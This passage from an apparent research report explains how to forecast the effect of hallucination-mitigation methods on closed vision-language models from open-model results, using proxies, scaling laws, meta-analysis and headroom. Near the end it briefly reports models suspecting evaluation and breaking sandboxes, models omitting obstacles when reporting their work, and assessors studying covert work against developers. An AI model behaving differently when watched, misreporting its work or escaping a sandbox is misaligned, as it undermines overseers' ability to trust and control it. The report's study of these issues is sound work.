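The two LLaVA models have the same developer, design and vision encoder, and they started with nearly the same hallucination rate, but the method removed more than twice as much hallucination from the larger one (13B). A researcher choosing a proxy for GPT-4V would reasonably have preferred the larger model, but its reduction would have predicted a hallucination rate of 14.6 percent for GPT-4V, far below the actual 23.9 percent. The smaller model's reduction would have predicted 22.7 percent. The comparison doesn't include coverage, so the larger model may also have deleted more real objects along with the invented ones.

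Training also affected the 7B and 13B models differently. After training on preference data from its own corrections, the 7B model rose from 1,456 to 1,491 in total score on MME, a broad test of perception, while the 13B model fell from 1,528 to 1,364. A team that tested only the 7B model would have missed this drop.

### Choosing a set of proxies

The evidence supports a rough order of preference:

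1. **A model that matches the target on whatever the method depends on.** For contrastive decoding, this means a model whose answers change in the same way when someone adds noise to the picture. Outsiders can measure this on both models.
2. **A sibling of similar capability and age.** The noise experiments suggest that siblings respond alike to some changes, but the LLaVA results show that they can also differ greatly. A sibling is a better choice if the developer has confirmed which components it shares with the target.
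3. **An unrelated model with similar scores and similar mistakes.** It should probably rank above a small, weak sibling, given how strongly accuracy predicted shared errors on HELM.
4. **A model trained on the target's answers.** Training of this kind can make the wording similar without making the models work alike.
5. **A model with the same broad design.** This describes nearly every candidate.

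Researchers who can test several models should usually choose a varied set rather than only closely related ones. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It tests ways of detecting hallucinated objects from a model's internal signals. One method, Contextual Lens, compares the internal state for a word with those for parts of the image. Another, SVAR, adds up the word's attention to the image. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

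| | Contextual Lens | SVAR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.4 | 79.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.9 | 76.2 |

The first three models all use versions of the language model Vicuna. The two signals average 83 and 84 on these models, so someone who tested only those would conclude that both work well. On the other three models, Contextual Lens averages 64 and SVAR averages 79. Success on all three related models therefore provided little more evidence about Gemma than success on one would have.

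Testing on varied models doesn't show why a result holds up. SVAR's scores turned out to depend mostly on how late a word comes in the caption, and hallucinations are more common later on. Word position alone, without any internal signal, averaged 80 across the six models. These are detection results, but a mitigation method could carry over to other models for an equally shallow reason, such as making captions shorter.

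For a claim about Gemini, a reasonable set would include the most capable Gemma model the researchers can run and strong models from at least two other developers. The number of models needed for a forecast is a statistical question, but even this small set can show whether an effect is confined to one family. If a method helps Gemma and harms the others, the claim that it would help Gemini depends on Gemini resembling Gemma in the relevant ways, which only Google can confirm. If the method helps all of them by similar amounts, the claim depends much less on that resemblance.

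## How can results from many open models be turned into a forecast?

Testing a method on a varied set of open models produces a list of effects, some large, some small and perhaps some harmful. The simplest forecast for a closed model is the average effect, but this ignores how capable the closed model is and how much the effects vary. Observational scaling laws can account for capability, and random-effects meta-analysis can account for the variation.

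### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes with a model's size or with the computation that went into training it. Developers usually fit one by training a series of models, which costs too much for most outside researchers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used nearly 100 language models that already existed. Some families get much more out of the same amount of training computation than others, so the researchers replaced computation with a measure of capability based on ordinary benchmark scores. Their procedure for a technique such as a new prompt has four steps:

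1. Collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks. For this step they used 77 base models (models without later training as assistants) from 21 families, and eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills.
2. Reduce each model's scores to a few capability numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture most of the differences between models. One component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation. Three captured about 97 percent.
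3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the capability numbers to performance on some task without the technique, and fit another curve to performance with it.
4. Calculate the target's capability numbers from its own benchmark scores, and read off the gap between the two curves at that point.

Each curve has the form

$$E = h\,\sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $S$ holds the capability numbers, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the loss for preference optimization. The ceiling $h$ came out as 1 in most of the experiments.

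Suppose researchers did this for a hallucination-mitigation method, using a single capability number $S$, and estimated the hallucination rate as $\sigma(-0.5 - 0.8S)$ without the method and $\sigma(-1.0 - 0.7S)$ with it.

| Capability $S$ | Without (%) | With (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average open model) | 37.8 | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 (strong open model) | 21.4 | 15.4 | 6.0 |
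| 2 (closed model) | 10.9 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The forecast for the closed model is a reduction of 2.6 points, about a quarter of the reduction for an average open model. This forecast is sensitive to the slope of the second curve. If the slope were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the forecast would drop to 0.9 points, while the reduction for the average open model would stay the same.

Outsiders can measure the closed model's rate without the method, but using it in place of the first curve's prediction can make the forecast misleading. If the measured rate is 6 percent instead of the predicted 10.9, comparing it with the 8.3 percent on the second curve would suggest that the method adds 2.3 points of hallucination. This is probably an artefact, because whatever makes the model better than expected from its capability score would presumably also lower its rate with the method. It would be safer to apply the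 curves' proportional reduction of 24 percent to the measured rate, which gives a reduction of 1.4 points, or to fit a single curve to the change in each model's rate.

### How good were the forecasts?

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, and forecast the results of 30 stronger ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They did this for two techniques, chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five chains of thought. They left GSM8K out of the capability numbers to avoid making the test too easy.

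The curves predicted the stronger models' accuracy well both with and without the techniques, and better than model size or training computation did. As capability increased, the benefit of chain-of-thought grew much more than the benefit of self-consistency. The benefit of a hallucination-mitigation method might instead shrink with capability, since stronger models have fewer errors left to remove, but the same procedure could describe either pattern.

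The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They call the forecasts for the two techniques reasonable but those for ordinary prompting "a bit off". This affects claims about a method because its forecast effect is the difference between two curves, so an error in either curve carries over into the effect.

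Closed models appear only in a separate experiment on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Using weaker models, the researchers accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of tasks and of GPT-4 on another. When they held out the top fifth of the models on one collection instead of the top tenth, the forecasts were somewhat too low. These experiments forecast only models' scores. The researchers forecast the effects of techniques only for open base models, so they did not check a forecast of a technique's effect on a closed model.

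All of these tasks used text, and neither technique was meant to reduce hallucination. Unlike steering, neither has to be adapted to each model. Ruan and colleagues note that their approach does not yet cover fine-tuning. The results therefore make it plausible that someone could forecast the effect of a prompt on a closed VLM, but they are much weaker evidence for forecasting the effects of steering or preference optimization.

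### Do the curves stay valid?

A forecast for a new closed model extends a curve fitted to older models, but newer models may not follow that curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. To find what score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training computation, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each amount, using about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. They then fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

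On four of six text benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. On hard mathematics, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected because training methods had improved. Hallucination rates could shift in the same way, since developers are working to reduce them. The boundary can't replace the pair of curves in a forecast, because it describes attainable scores and not the effect of a technique. Using it also requires estimating the target model's training compute, which many companies don't publish.

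Other work questions how reliable such curves are in the first place:

- Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance improves as language models get better at predicting text. The results closely fitted a linear law in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.
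- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in observational scaling laws is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the components fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. A model that separates size, capability and measurement error predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

Kearns's objection applies particularly to hallucination. Capability scores based on mathematics and programming may be poor predictors of whether a model can see that a bench is missing from an image, so a forecast for a VLM should include image benchmark scores.

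*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a more flexible neural network. The network predicted accuracy on 66 text tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on unseen model families. However, its inputs include a model's accuracy at earlier stages of training, which usually only the developer has for a closed model.

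### Forecasts for vision-language models

The closest equivalent for VLMs forecasts benchmark scores from the language model each VLM is built on. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 150 VLMs on 34 language models, using the same type of vision encoder and the same training recipe. They condensed each language model's text scores into one capability number, then used that number and the amount of image training to predict average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks. A formula fitted to models with up to 8 billion parameters predicted the early accuracy of two 72-billion-parameter VLMs to within 1.9 and 0.7 points. It also predicted results well for four model families, each left out of the fit in turn, apart from a few noticeable misses.

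Some of the 35 benchmarks test for hallucination, so this is evidence that capability can predict something close to a hallucination rate. But the study didn't test any mitigation method. An outsider also couldn't apply the formula to GPT-6 Astra, because that would require the model's text scores from before its image training, the amount of that training, and some reason to think that OpenAI's training recipe resembles the study's.

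A single capability number can also hide differences in how VLMs improve. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models from the InternVL and QwenVL families on detailed images at several sizes. They describe the error rate as

$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the language model, $R$ is the number of tokens that represent the image, and $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large both became. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly errors fall as $N$ and $R$ grow. The two families were much more alike in $\alpha$ than in $\beta$, which differed by more than a factor of ten. Two VLMs could therefore have the same overall score when one has a better language model and the other takes in more of the image.

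About 31 percent of the question results in that study averaged below 20 percent accuracy across all model and image sizes. If some hallucinations also persist as models grow, a curve that keeps falling toward zero will overestimate how much a stronger model improves without a mitigation method. But the questions were multiple-choice tests of perception and reasoning, so the share of hallucinations that persist could be quite different.

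An effect may not change steadily with model size. *HIVE* (2026) compares VLMs' accuracy when they reason from hallucinated descriptions and from faithful ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was 9.4 percent more accurate with hallucinated descriptions, while the 7-billion and 72-billion versions were slightly less accurate. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have forecast a large gain for the biggest.

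Data on small models are also scarce. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the developers of contrastive decoding, attention penalties and several other methods tested them on models with at least 7 billion parameters, so the methods' effect at 0.5 billion is unknown. Small models require the least compute to add to a curve, but they may hallucinate for different reasons than larger models do. If so, adding them could distort the curve in the range that matters for a closed model.

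### Choosing which models to run

A research group that can't afford to run a method on dozens of VLMs can choose a smaller set with a criterion called V-optimality. For a linear relationship, the expected prediction error over all candidate models is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[S^{\top}S\,(S_M^{\top}S_M)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $S$ is a table of every candidate's capability numbers, $S_M$ contains only the rows for the chosen models, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the matrix. With one capability number per model, the expression is the sum of the squared numbers for all candidates divided by the same sum for the chosen models.

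If six candidate models have capabilities of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the squares add up to 28. Running the method on the models at −1 and 1 gives 28/2 = 14, while running it on those at −3 and 3 gives 28/18, or about 1.6. The second pair gives about a ninth of the expected error with the same number of runs, because points far apart determine the slope of a line better than points close together. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, so researchers can choose the models before they have any results for the method.

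Ruan and colleagues selected models by whole family, checking every combination of families within a budget. Twelve of their 47 models reproduced the main trends for chain-of-thought and self-consistency, and the curves changed little once a set had a little over eight models. Random sets did much worse, even with 16 or more models. One of their recommended sets has eight models: three sizes of Llama-2, two each of Phi and MPT, and Mixtral. These are text models from 2023 and 2024, so a VLM study would need to repeat the calculation on current VLMs.

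Testing only the two most extreme models can't show whether the relationship curves between them. *Prescriptive Scaling* uses a related criterion, I-optimality, with a bonus for covering the whole range of training computation and a budget based on model size. Zhang and colleagues nearly reproduced their full results with about 20 percent of the evaluation budget, and with 5 percent on two benchmarks. To forecast results for a closed frontier model, it would make sense to spend more of the budget on the strongest open VLMs, because they are closest to that model.

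### A random-effects meta-analysis

With results from only a handful of families, fitting two curves on three capability numbers isn't realistic. A simpler alternative is random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ. The reduction measured in family $i$ is

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the average reduction across families, $u_i$ is how far this family's true reduction lies from the average, and $e_i$ is measurement error. The standard deviation of the $u_i$, written $\tau$, describes how much the method's effect really varies between families.

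As an invented example, suppose a method reduced the hallucination rate in eight families by 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 9 and 12 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 1.7. The mean is 6 points and its standard error is 1.2. The results vary more than measurement error alone would explain, and subtracting that error leaves $\tau = 3$. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average reduction is

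$$6 \pm 1.96 \times 1.2 \approx 3.6 \text{ to } 8.4$$

This interval is well above zero, so the method clearly helps on average. But a closed model is one model, and its own effect may be far from the average. The 95 percent prediction interval for the true reduction in one further family is

$$6 \pm 2.45\sqrt{3^2 + 1.2^2} \approx -1.9 \text{ to } 13.9$$

The square root combines the variation between families with the uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier is 2.45 (from a t distribution with six degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96 because $\tau$ is estimated from only eight families. A reduction of −1.9 points is an increase in hallucination, so the method could still do harm in a new family even though its average benefit is clear. On these assumptions, the chance of that is about 6 percent.

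Testing more families wouldn't narrow the forecast much. With 80 families and the same variation, the confidence interval would shrink to 5.2–6.8, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0 to 12, because it reflects real differences between models. Narrowing the prediction interval substantially would require finding out what causes those differences.

With very few models, the prediction interval can be too wide to be useful. In Lai and Huang's test with misleading text, the two-step method changed the accuracy of three open models by +38.3, +9.5 and −9.8 points. If we treat these as three independent draws, the 95 percent prediction interval for another model runs from about −108 to +133 points. That range covers every possible change in accuracy, so the closed models' gains of 20 to 76 points were certain to fall inside it.

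Even eight families give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. In the example, the results are compatible with any value from about 1.5 to 6.8. Measuring reductions in percentage points also causes problems when starting rates differ. If the closed model hallucinates in 6 percent of its answers, a reduction of 13.9 points is impossible. Researchers can avoid this by analysing the logarithm of the ratio of the rate with the method to the rate without it, then converting the interval back.

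### Is the closed model another draw from the same population?

The prediction interval assumes that the target is like another family drawn from the same population as the other eight. Before seeing the results, the researchers must have no reason to expect the target's effect to be larger or smaller than the effects in those eight, though it doesn't have to resemble any one of them. They do have reasons to expect a different effect in a frontier model, because it is probably more capable than any model in the set, its developer may already have trained it against the same errors, and it may reason before every answer.

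The same eight reductions show how much this can matter. Suppose the families are evenly spaced in capability, from 1 for the weakest to 8 for the strongest, and their reductions in that order are 12, 9, 7, 6, 6, 4, 3 and 1. The meta-analysis gives the same interval as before, centred on 6, because it does not use the order. A straight line fitted to the results predicts that a closed model with capability 10 would hallucinate 1.6 points more with the method than without it. This prediction is also unreliable, because it lies two steps beyond the data and the decline could level off near zero, but the downward trend still makes a reduction of 6 points a poor forecast.

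Researchers can include capability in the meta-analysis by replacing $\mu$ with a line or curve. The result resembles an observational scaling law that also allows for differences between families. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to text benchmarks in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. In their model, a language model's abilities depend on its size, the amount of training text, and a random effect shared by its family. They fitted it to 285 models from 170 families and calculated 95 percent prediction intervals for larger models left out of the fit. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores.

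That is encouraging, but Cai and colleagues could estimate each family's effect because their data included smaller versions of the held-out models. Nobody outside Anthropic has results for a steering method on a smaller Claude model. Calculating the intervals also requires each model's size and amount of training text, which aren't public for many closed models. Cai and colleagues caution that model families aren't a random sample from a larger population, so the intervals express uncertainty only if the statistical model is right.

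Families may not be independent either, since some share a language model, as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP do. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) points out that forecasts of text performance seldom account for which models descend from which, even though shared ancestry often makes performance similar. If the eight families in the example were built on three language models, the interval could be much too narrow.

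### Testing the forecast on open models

Researchers can test a forecasting procedure by treating one family of open models as if it were closed. They set aside all their results for the mitigation method on that family, forecast the method's effect from its results on the other families, and compare the forecast with the effect they measured. They repeat this for every family.

For the family with the 12-point reduction in the invented example, the average of the other seven families gives a forecast of 5.1 points, which is 6.9 too low. Forecasting each of the eight families this way gives an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 6 for a forecast of no change. So the average of the other families is a useful but imprecise forecast here.

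The interval also needs testing against each left-out family, with an allowance for measurement error. Without the family at 12, the prediction interval for a new family's true reduction runs from −0.7 to 11.0. The measured 12 has a standard error of 1.7, and allowing for that widens the interval to between −2.2 and 12.5, which includes the 12. Eight families are a weak test because both good and poor intervals could pass or fail it. If the tests were independent, intervals that cover 95 percent of new families would include all eight results about 66 percent of the time, and intervals that cover only 80 percent would do so about 17 percent of the time.

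The test is fair only if the researchers leave out everything they wouldn't have for a closed model. They should exclude the whole family, including smaller versions and models built on the same language model, and refit every part of the forecast without it. Ruan and colleagues refitted their capability numbers on the 47 weaker models for this reason, but their 30 stronger models included larger versions of Llama-2, whose smallest version was among the 47. For the held-out family, the researchers should also use only benchmark scores and ordinary answers, since they would have nothing else for a closed model.

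A forecast for a frontier model has to work for a family that is both new and stronger than the rest. Leaving out an average family tests only whether the forecast works for a new family, because the remaining families include both stronger and weaker ones. Leaving out the strongest family and forecasting its result from the weaker ones is a harder and more relevant test. With the reductions in order of capability, the average of the other seven families predicts a reduction of 6.7 points for the strongest family, and a straight line through them predicts 1.3. The measured reduction was 1 point, so the line would do better on this test, even though the meta-analysis had seemed to perform reasonably well across all eight families.

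Researchers can also fit the forecast to last year's open models and check it on this year's, as *Prescriptive Scaling* does for benchmark scores. They would then have tested it on newer, stronger and unrelated models before applying it to a closed one. These tests still can't account for anything unique to the closed model, such as hidden instructions or training that no open developer has used. But if the forecast is off by 5 points on the strongest open family, researchers have little reason to expect a smaller error on an even stronger closed model.

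## What can be learned about a closed model without testing the method on it?

Facts about the closed model can improve a forecast based on open ones. Anyone with an account can send the closed model the questions named in the claim and count its mistakes, which gives its error rate without the method. Developers' documents, independent benchmarks and results on related models can provide further evidence. None of this shows the error rate with the method, but the rate without it limits how much the method could reduce errors. Sometimes that limit is so low that the size of the effect on open models hardly matters.

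### Headroom

A model's error rate without a method limits how much the method can reduce it. Researchers call this room for improvement headroom. In Woo and colleagues' POPE results, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 11.5 percent of questions about absent objects, and GPT-4o to 1.6 percent. A method that lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate by 5 percentage points couldn't lower GPT-4o's by as much.

Side effects also matter more when headroom is small, because there are more right answers to spoil. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of questions wrong, and a method corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy improves only if

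$$c\,e > s\,(1-e)$$

If the method makes 1 percent of a model's right answers wrong, it has to correct more than 4 percent of the wrong answers to reduce the total number of errors in a model that errs on 20 percent of questions, and more than 32 percent in a model that errs on 3 percent.

The counts from *CONCOR*'s five-object test on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much this could matter for two contrastive methods, SID and AvisC. The last row applies their rates to a hypothetical closed model that starts at 97 percent.

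| | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices corrected | 50% | 44% |
| Right choices spoiled | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| LLaVA's accuracy | 71.1 → 81.5% | 71.1 → 83.1% |
| Accuracy of a model starting at 97% | 97 → 93.0% | 97 → 97.3% |

Both methods improved LLaVA by 10 points or more, but if SID changed right and wrong answers at the same rates on the stronger model, it would more than double that model's errors. The rates would probably differ, because a stronger model may be more confident in its right answers, so fewer of them would change, and its remaining errors may be harder to correct. Even so, a method that helps LLaVA a lot could hurt a model that is nearly always right.

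### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to how much room current closed models have to improve. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, some with images and some without. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, so even a perfect method could add only 2 to 4 points. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. If that share holds for the five best models, removing every visual error would add 1.5 to 2.9 points. (The error rate on image questions must be higher, because the 544 questions include text-only ones.) A method that acts only on errors caused by text expectations would add even less, as the earlier calculation with two kinds of error showed.

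The models have more room to improve in consistency. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related prompts, and Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model succeeded across both repeated tries and the variants in a family. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. All five scored 100 percent on a looser measure that credits a model for succeeding at least once, so they can evidently do these tasks but don't do them every time.

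Given that pattern, resampling and abstention might help, because they act on errors that appear in some responses but not others. Methods that rely on more reasoning look less promising for images, because Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A self-checking prompt would probably help less with images than results on text questions suggest.

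These scores don't give an error rate for ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model. This selection makes the test harder than a random set of easy questions, although the best models tested still made few mistakes.

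### Headroom on other image tests

A closed model can have much more room to improve on one kind of image question than on another. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 percent of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but 85.6 percent of questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given distance. Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort scored 89.5 and 80.6 percent. A method that fixed half of Astra's errors would therefore add about 3 points on the first kind and 7 on the second.

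People scored 71.3 percent on the threshold questions, lower than both models, although they answered a different subset. Methods that learn from human corrections, such as RLHF-V, could therefore learn errors on questions like these if people make the corrections by eye.

The best scores in *HumanSightBench* are much lower in some areas, at 45.3 percent for recognizing text content and 50.0 percent for visual reasoning. Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but ranked below Qwen-3.8-Max on color perception. An overall score would therefore be a poor guide to how many color errors a method could remove from Astra.

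Open models' errors can help predict which errors a closed model will make. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the most common single causes of failure were missing a decisive visual cue (21 percent) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20 percent). On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. So if several strong open models miss the same cue, a closed model that fails the task has a fair chance of missing it too. However, a method may not correct the same mistake equally well in different models.

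Unlike CHAIR and AMBER, these three tests don't count invented objects in free-form descriptions, and they don't replace measurements on the tasks the claim covers. Someone forecasting a method's effect on AMBER would do better to run the closed model on AMBER and have people classify its errors, which requires access only to the model's text output.

The newest models may complicate that measurement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes its behavior in ordinary use harder to predict. A long list of POPE questions looks very much like a test, and a model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful about naming a small object, though the suspicion wouldn't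 help it see the object.

### System cards

Developers describe how they tested each major model in a document called a system card. The recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are of limited help for learning a model's hallucination rate on images.

The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of safe responses to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra could score perfectly on this measure and still describe objects that are not in the image. OpenAI also warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. For the same reason, even if successive cards reported hallucination rates, those rates might not show a trend.

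Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer. In an automated behavioral audit, the model was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". Those inputs could include images, but the summary gives no separate result for them, so it doesn't provide the error rate needed for a forecast. The card's multimodal tests cover charts, computer-aided design, computer use and PDF documents, and its section on hallucinations covers factual hallucinations. A better score on charts suggests better perception of charts, but would be weak evidence about invented objects in photographs.

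The score a developer reports can also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a special adapter and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The gap would probably be much smaller on a simple image question, but a forecaster who takes the "without" figure from a developer should still check that users get the same setup.

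### How often models guess

Developers' published hallucination figures often concern factual knowledge. According to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub*, OpenAI's public safety hub used two sets of factual questions in 2025, SimpleQA and PersonQA. Such figures give some indication of how willing a model is to answer when it is unsure, which varies greatly among current models.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses on the questions it does not answer correctly. Its test, AA-Omniscience, covers factual knowledge but not images. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the figures for the other models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

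| Model | Guesses per 100 questions it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 |

On this test, a rule that makes a model decline to answer when it is unsure could prevent at most 59 wrong answers for Astra and at most 4 for Argon. An average from open models would not show this difference.

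These numbers should not be used for images. A model may detect that it lacks a fact, such as an obscure politician's name, and decline to answer, yet fail to detect that it has misread a picture. How often a model declines can also change with a single update. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Researchers who want to forecast the benefit of abstention on images should therefore include unanswerable image questions in their test of the closed model and count how often it already declines.

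### Published transcripts

A transcript of a model's answer can prove that a kind of error occurs, but not how often it occurs. People tend to post failures because they are striking, and developers choose examples to illustrate a point. OpenAI, for instance, added samples of Astra's reasoning to its system card to illustrate cases its monitoring had flagged.

Kelly and colleagues used widely shared posts of elementary mistakes to decide which kinds of task to cover, then wrote new questions to measure how often models failed. A forecaster could do the same on a smaller scale. If users keep posting pictures in which a closed model miscounts fingers, that is a reason to include counting in the test, but it doesn't show that most of the model's errors are counting errors.

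Transcripts can also mislead about the cause of an error. If a model writes that it sees four propellers "as is typical of a drone", it may have been unable to count the propellers and added the remark about typical drones afterward.

### Earlier versions and siblings

Results on an earlier version of the target go out of date quickly, even though the company presumably reuses some of its technology. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, but that their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. A method that had worked on the older models by helping with the easier problems would have had much less room to improve the newer models, while one that helped with geometry might still have had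 room.

Newer versions don't improve in every respect. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. But according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than the older GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Although neither result is specific to images, they show why a forecaster should remeasure the "without" rate on the current version instead of reusing the last version's.

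Sibling models released together can be much more informative. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ in their safeguards, so tests on ordinary photographs should give much the same results on either. The safeguards can still affect some tests. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic answers it with Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security. A researcher testing a method on microscope images could therefore be measuring Opus 5 for part of the test.

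### Asking a developer to run the test

When a method needs a model's weights, only someone with access to them can run it. The developer could run code that outside researchers submit. For a POPE-style test, it would need to publish only four numbers: the "yes" rates for present and absent objects, with and without the method. These reveal little about how the model works. Publishing the number of settings tried would also help readers tell a failed method from a hasty trial. The result would be more useful if the researchers published their forecast first and the developer agreed in advance to release the result whatever it shows.

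Existing programs for outside researchers have mostly served other purposes. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the subjects included long unsupervised tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Anthropic's verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences let approved users work with fewer safeguards. This changes which requests the model will answer, but it doesn't give users access to the internal states needed to test a steering vector.

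In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own internal tests on each other's publicly released models, and OpenAI lists hallucination among the subjects. The exercise is a useful precedent for sharing results, but it did not compare models with and without a mitigation method.

### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, both companies went further and let outside evaluators work inside them. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

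The last exception would matter for a hallucination-mitigation method. A steering vector has to go into particular layers, so METR's staff would probably need Anthropic's engineers to run at least part of the test.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the subject of each:

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
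| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyzing models during training, for debugging and alignment |

None of these assignments covers hallucination mitigation, and neither does METR's work at Anthropic, which concerns risks, incidents and company practices. Goodfire's assignment is the closest in technique. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its researchers will analyze model internals, and testing a steering vector requires similar access. Extending such an assignment to one mitigation method looks technically feasible, but OpenAI would have to agree.

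The companies also keep some control over access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak with. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak with other employees.

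Publication rights vary by company and by evaluator. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

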